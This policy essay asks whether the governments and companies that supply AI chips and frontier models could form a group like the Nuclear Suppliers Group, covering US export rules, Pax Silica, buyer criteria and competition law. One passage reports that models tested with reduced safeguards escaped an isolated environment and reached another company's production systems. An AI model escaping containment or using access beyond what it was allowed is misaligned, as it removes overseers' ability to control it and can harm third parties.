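A supplier gains little by sealing its models if a competitor will sell an equally capable one on looser terms. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem and agreed on common conditions for buyers. The governments that control advanced AI chips could probably do the same, because so few companies can make the chips. An agreement on models would be weaker and might delay an excluded country by only a few months, since Chinese companies publish models that are not far behind the best American ones.

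### Who the suppliers are

Chips are the most concentrated part of the frontier AI supply chain. According to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), TSMC in Taiwan makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services, and a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the strongest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems in the United States and China.

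Most frontier AI suppliers are companies, while the NSG's members are governments. Companies also make centrifuges, but governments control their exports through licences, so the difference is smaller than it looks. However, nuclear export licensing was routine long before 2011, whereas American AI developers mostly chose their own customers until June 2026.

The US government is also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, one of the main suppliers. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, the first time it had done this to an American company. The dispute would make it harder for the government to make promises on behalf of its AI industry.

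### The American tiers and what replaced them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much wider scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies could import chips with few restrictions, countries under an American arms embargo could import almost none, and all others faced caps. Woodward and Rogoyski note that BIS also put model weights under export control for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

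Allies in the middle tier objected. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, mentions Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, and argues that export controls should constrain adversaries instead of allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked the planned repeal to gaining leverage in deals with individual countries.

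The Gulf states soon got such deals. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended continuing these partnerships, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. The terms were bilateral, so the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are essential to making the chips, had no formal say in them.

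The Commerce Department published no criteria when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter: a law on emerging technologies, and a regulation on diversion to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used them to require a licence for every foreigner in the world, which the firm calls unprecedented. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, and lost it within days. The first "trusted partners" the department exempted were all American.

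The latest rule, which BIS (2026) released on 15 November, again covers chips. It aims to stop Chinese companies and others from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the department's unit of processing performance. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small installation by current standards.

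Suppliers also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The United States therefore ended 2026 with detailed public rules on chips, including chips that customers use remotely, but no public test for who may receive a frontier model. A foreign government that wants access has no published conditions to meet. Tech Policy Press describes a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials decide which models to release, which to ban and which to reserve for approved users.

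### What other governments have joined

The nearest thing to a suppliers' group is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by June 2026 it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. Bean considers it promising but notes complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused, and that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

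Ten Pax Silica governments went further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology, including software and know-how, agreed to protect it against illicit transfer, and planned five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the result as political cooperation without treaty obligations. The NSG's guidelines are not binding either, so the declaration is no weaker in that respect. The larger gap is that the ten governments did not say who may have the technology.

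The list of signatories is also odd for a suppliers' group. The UAE and Qatar signed, though they mainly buy AI technology, while the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. India and Israel signed, though both would fail the first nuclear criterion because they are outside the NPT. Singapore signed the same day BIS announced new licence requirements for chips going there, so signing evidently did not earn it the Commerce Department's trust.

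China objected at once. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle", much as Iran calls the NSG an exclusive club.

The G7 came closer to addressing who qualifies. At its June summit in Evian, while the ban on foreigners was in force, leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* adds that these partners could have been either allied nations or companies. The United States lifted the ban two weeks later, which removed the most urgent reason to agree on a scheme.

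### Proposals for a group

O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, proposed the most complete scheme, "Chips for Peace". Its members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and preventing outsiders from undercutting either commitment. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and a country that broke the rules could lose its access to chips and models. The group would at first resemble COCOM, through which Western governments coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc, but most countries willing to accept the terms could join.

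Conditional sharing is the best part of O'Keefe's plan because it gives countries without AI companies a reason to support the controls, but it is hard to carry out. O'Keefe warns that a country might take the chips or weights and then leave, so members must share something useful that they can later withdraw, such as access over the internet rather than chips. O'Keefe also doubts whether inspectors could verify at an acceptable cost how members use their chips, and whether governments would regulate their own military AI as strictly as they regulate private companies.

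Two proposals focus on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT, to keep frontier training out of states where it is more likely to be unsafe or insecure. An international agency would work alongside it to develop and monitor safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes sorting buyers into classes that determine which chips they may have and how many. Violators could lose export privileges and even updates to the basic software on their chips, and the NSG has no comparable penalty.

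Critics doubt that controls on chips can last. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market. It recommends combining several kinds of control so that none has to work alone. These are strong reasons not to rely on denying access permanently, but they matter less for a group that aims to delay some buyers and attach conditions to sales to others, which is roughly what the nuclear suppliers have achieved.

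### The six criteria, translated

The first criterion in paragraph 6(a), NPT membership and compliance, has no real counterpart for frontier AI because no treaty commits countries to keep it away from dangerous uses. Suppliers would struggle to write a broad treaty because they want some of those uses for themselves. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

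Membership in the Biological Weapons Convention would be a weak test of buyers for a supplier worried about engineered diseases. The treaty has no inspectorate, and nearly every country has joined, including North Korea. The test would also exclude Israel, which has not joined.

AI suppliers would also have no equivalent of a safeguards record to consult, because no international body investigates how countries use AI. The closest institutions are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models. They could tell a supplier what a model can do, but not whether a government has misused one. Both also belong to supplier governments, so a refused country would have little reason to accept their findings. The IAEA Board, by contrast, includes many countries that sell no nuclear technology.

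Export controls are easier to translate to AI. A supplier can check whether the buyer's country has laws on reselling chips and renting them out to foreigners, though there are no common AI guidelines for that country to follow. Those laws would also have to be enforced. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) describes the department's 31 May guidance, which clarified that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence. FDD concludes that American firms may have been making such sales for over a year. If the leading supplier can miss such sales under its own controls, a buyer's claim that its controls work is worth checking.

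The agreement with the supplier is the easiest to write, and BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) already contains most of the terms. Under the rule, a company in an allied country had to sign a certificate before importing chips without a licence. It promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users, resell them outside the allied group without permission, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The main change would be to have the buyer's government sign too, since a company cannot promise that its own state will not seize the chips. "Safeguards in perpetuity" would be excessive for a model that will be out of date in a year, but chips need a promise that covers their working life.

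Physical protection requirements would also work well for AI. Under the Diffusion Rule, an allied company could keep controlled model weights in a data centre outside the allied countries only if the building met listed security requirements. A group of AI suppliers could adopt a similar standard and revise it regularly, as the IAEA does with its guidance on guarding nuclear material.

On safety, suppliers can refer to declarations and scientific reports, but they have nothing like the Convention on Nuclear Safety. O'Keefe accepts that the content of safety standards is still an open question. Any standard should also apply to the suppliers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had removed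 the safeguards and failed to isolate the models. A recipient could reasonably ask why it should prove to a supplier that it handles a model safely when the supplier has failed to do so itself.

All six nuclear criteria apply to countries, which makes them a poor fit for AI. Anthropic's customers are mostly companies and individuals, and one company may have staff in 30 countries. BIS dealt with this by looking at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. That works for chips, which go to a few large buyers, but it would not have helped Anthropic separate foreign users from American ones in June. A usable test for models would have to cover the country, the organisation and the individual user.

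### Would a supplier cartel hold?

An agreement among suppliers is most likely to last if there are few of them, they want the same thing, they can see one another's sales, and buyers have no other source. Chips come closer to meeting these conditions than models do.

| Condition | Chips | Cloud computing | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, with one dominant manufacturer | A few large ones and many small ones | Few at the frontier, more just behind it |
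| Shared interest | Fairly strong among allied governments, weaker among sellers | Weak | Weak, especially between the United States and China |
| Visible transfers | Partly, since chips are physical but buyers can divert them | Mostly to the provider alone | To the supplier alone, and not at all for copied weights |
| No outside source | Largely true of the best chips | Less true as China builds data centres | False for all but the newest abilities |

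The nuclear suppliers gave up few sales in 2011, because hardly anyone was trying to buy an enrichment plant. AI suppliers would be refusing customers they badly want. Woodward and Rogoyski describe developers whose borrowing far exceeds their earnings, so each would be tempted to sell to a country that the others had turned down. Licences can remove that temptation within one country but not between rival countries, and American and Chinese companies are competing for the same foreign customers. In *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, Stan (2026) reports that China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation in the same week that the G7 was discussing trusted partners.

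The United States and China share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI abilities from criminals and terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons on a similarly narrow basis. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Washington could offer Beijing tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for Chinese restraint. China would then risk losing that access if it published a model of the same class. But the United States would be giving its main rival access to a model that it briefly withheld from its allies, and Congress would probably object.

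A shipment of chips is easier to observe than a copied file, but observing it doesn't reveal who will use the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on the ability to check how buyers use the chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and block equivalent access through the cloud, none of which the controls themselves provide. Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) names Malaysia as one place where subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies may have been receiving the best American chips.

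NSG members notify one another when they refuse a sale, and AI suppliers could do the same. A cloud company that turned away a suspicious customer would tell the others. This would probably do more good than another declaration of principles, and it would not require agreement on who qualifies.

**Outside sources.** Chinese models have trailed U.S. models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the recent gap at two to three months. Both gaps are short compared with the time a country needs to develop a centrifuge, and some of the Chinese models are free to download.

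The gap was wider for hacking, at least in mid-2026. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint British and American test, published in July, of the open-weight model Kimi K3. On 41 real flaws in a widely used browser component, K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20. On a simulated company network, K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got those results.

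A country that was denied an American model that summer could therefore have downloaded a good substitute for many ordinary purposes, but not for the hardest cyberattacks. That is a reason to make any agreement on models narrow. Suppliers that tried to withhold general ability would mostly lose customers. Withholding only the newest hacking or biological abilities might give defenders several months to prepare.

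China could also stop publishing its best models, for example after someone used one against Chinese targets. Countries that count on those models in case the United States cuts off their access to American ones would then lose that fallback, and a supplier group would become easier to sustain.

### Design choices

The United States spent four years trying to bar new countries from enrichment and reprocessing before it accepted criteria instead. Its ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, and allied governments began asking for exemptions within days. The problem in both cases was that a ban treats friendly countries like hostile ones. The Diffusion Rule's named tiers had a milder form of the same problem. Under criteria, Estonia could have seen which requirements it didn't meet and worked to meet them.

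But the nuclear criteria took seven years to negotiate, and developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. The G8's approach suits AI better. A small group of the main suppliers could apply a draft for one year, renew it if it worked, and invite others to join before making it permanent.

The NSG decides by consensus, so Turkey could delay the 2011 text for two years. An AI group could not wait that long to revise a capability limit, so a large majority of its members should be able to update the technical limits.

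Majority voting on everything would go too far. The Netherlands would be unlikely to let other governments decide whom ASML may supply, and the United States would probably ignore a vote it lost on its own models. Consensus is the better rule for admitting members and for exempting a buyer from the criteria, although India's exemption in 2008 shows that a powerful member can still get a buyer exempted.

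The nuclear suppliers kept wide discretion, which lets a cautious government refuse a doubtful buyer but also lets a careless government approve one. American policy on AI models in 2026 left nearly everything to the government's discretion. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the government as relying on "ad hoc legal contortions" because Congress had passed no framework. Fixed tests would be fairer to buyers, and suppliers could write them to cover security, resale and ownership.

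AI suppliers could not write a test for a buyer's intent. With no AI treaty and no inspectors, they would need discretion more than nuclear suppliers do. They could limit abuse of that discretion by giving refused buyers written reasons. They should also state that meeting the tests does not entitle a buyer to a sale, to avoid the dispute that the word "eligible" caused in paragraph 7 of the NSG guidelines.

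O'Keefe's options for refused countries include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe also wants the likely recipients to shape the offer from the start, which the nuclear suppliers never allowed. Access to a model is in one way a better consolation than reactor fuel, because few hospitals or ministries need the weights and the customer still gets most of what it wanted.

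The value of the offer depends on whether the supplier can be trusted to keep the service running. For years the United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same with AI and recommend negotiated guarantees of access.

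A useful guarantee would give customers several months' notice before a cut-off, except in an emergency, which the supplier would have to explain. Suppliers could also keep a sealed, slightly older model in a neutral country for customers who lost access for political reasons, as the IAEA keeps uranium in Kazakhstan. Without such protections, refused customers will look elsewhere. CEPA, a Washington research institute, reports that European and Asian customers were already seeking less erratic sources after the June ban.

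### Leading companies and competition law

A suppliers' group could protect the companies already ahead. Those companies would help write the security standards, and a standard that only the largest cloud companies can afford to meet would exclude smaller ones, whatever its purpose. The November chip rule already favours American companies abroad. A Malaysian data-centre operator needs a licence for advanced chips, while a qualifying American competitor in the same country does not. BIS may have good reason to trust the American company more, but the rule still puts the Malaysian one at a disadvantage.

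The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the related worry that governments can use restrictions on access as political leverage over AI companies. The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration makes this more than theoretical. O'Keefe suggests leaving models without dangerous abilities out of the agreement, which would partly address the worry because most small developers would never deal with the group. It would not help a company that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights, because no agreement against copying could allow that.

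Competition law is a problem mainly if companies run the group themselves. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both restrict agreements between competitors, and a joint refusal to supply a customer can violate them even if the companies want to prevent harm. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met to decide which countries to refuse, they would run a serious legal risk. Each company can safely decide alone, but a customer it refuses can go to another.

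The NSG avoids this difficulty because governments make the agreement and companies obey their own government's licensing decisions. An AI group could do the same. Where companies need to share information directly, such as the names of customers they have refused, the US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. That defence does not apply under EU law, so companies with European customers would have to assess for themselves whether the exchange complied with Article 101.
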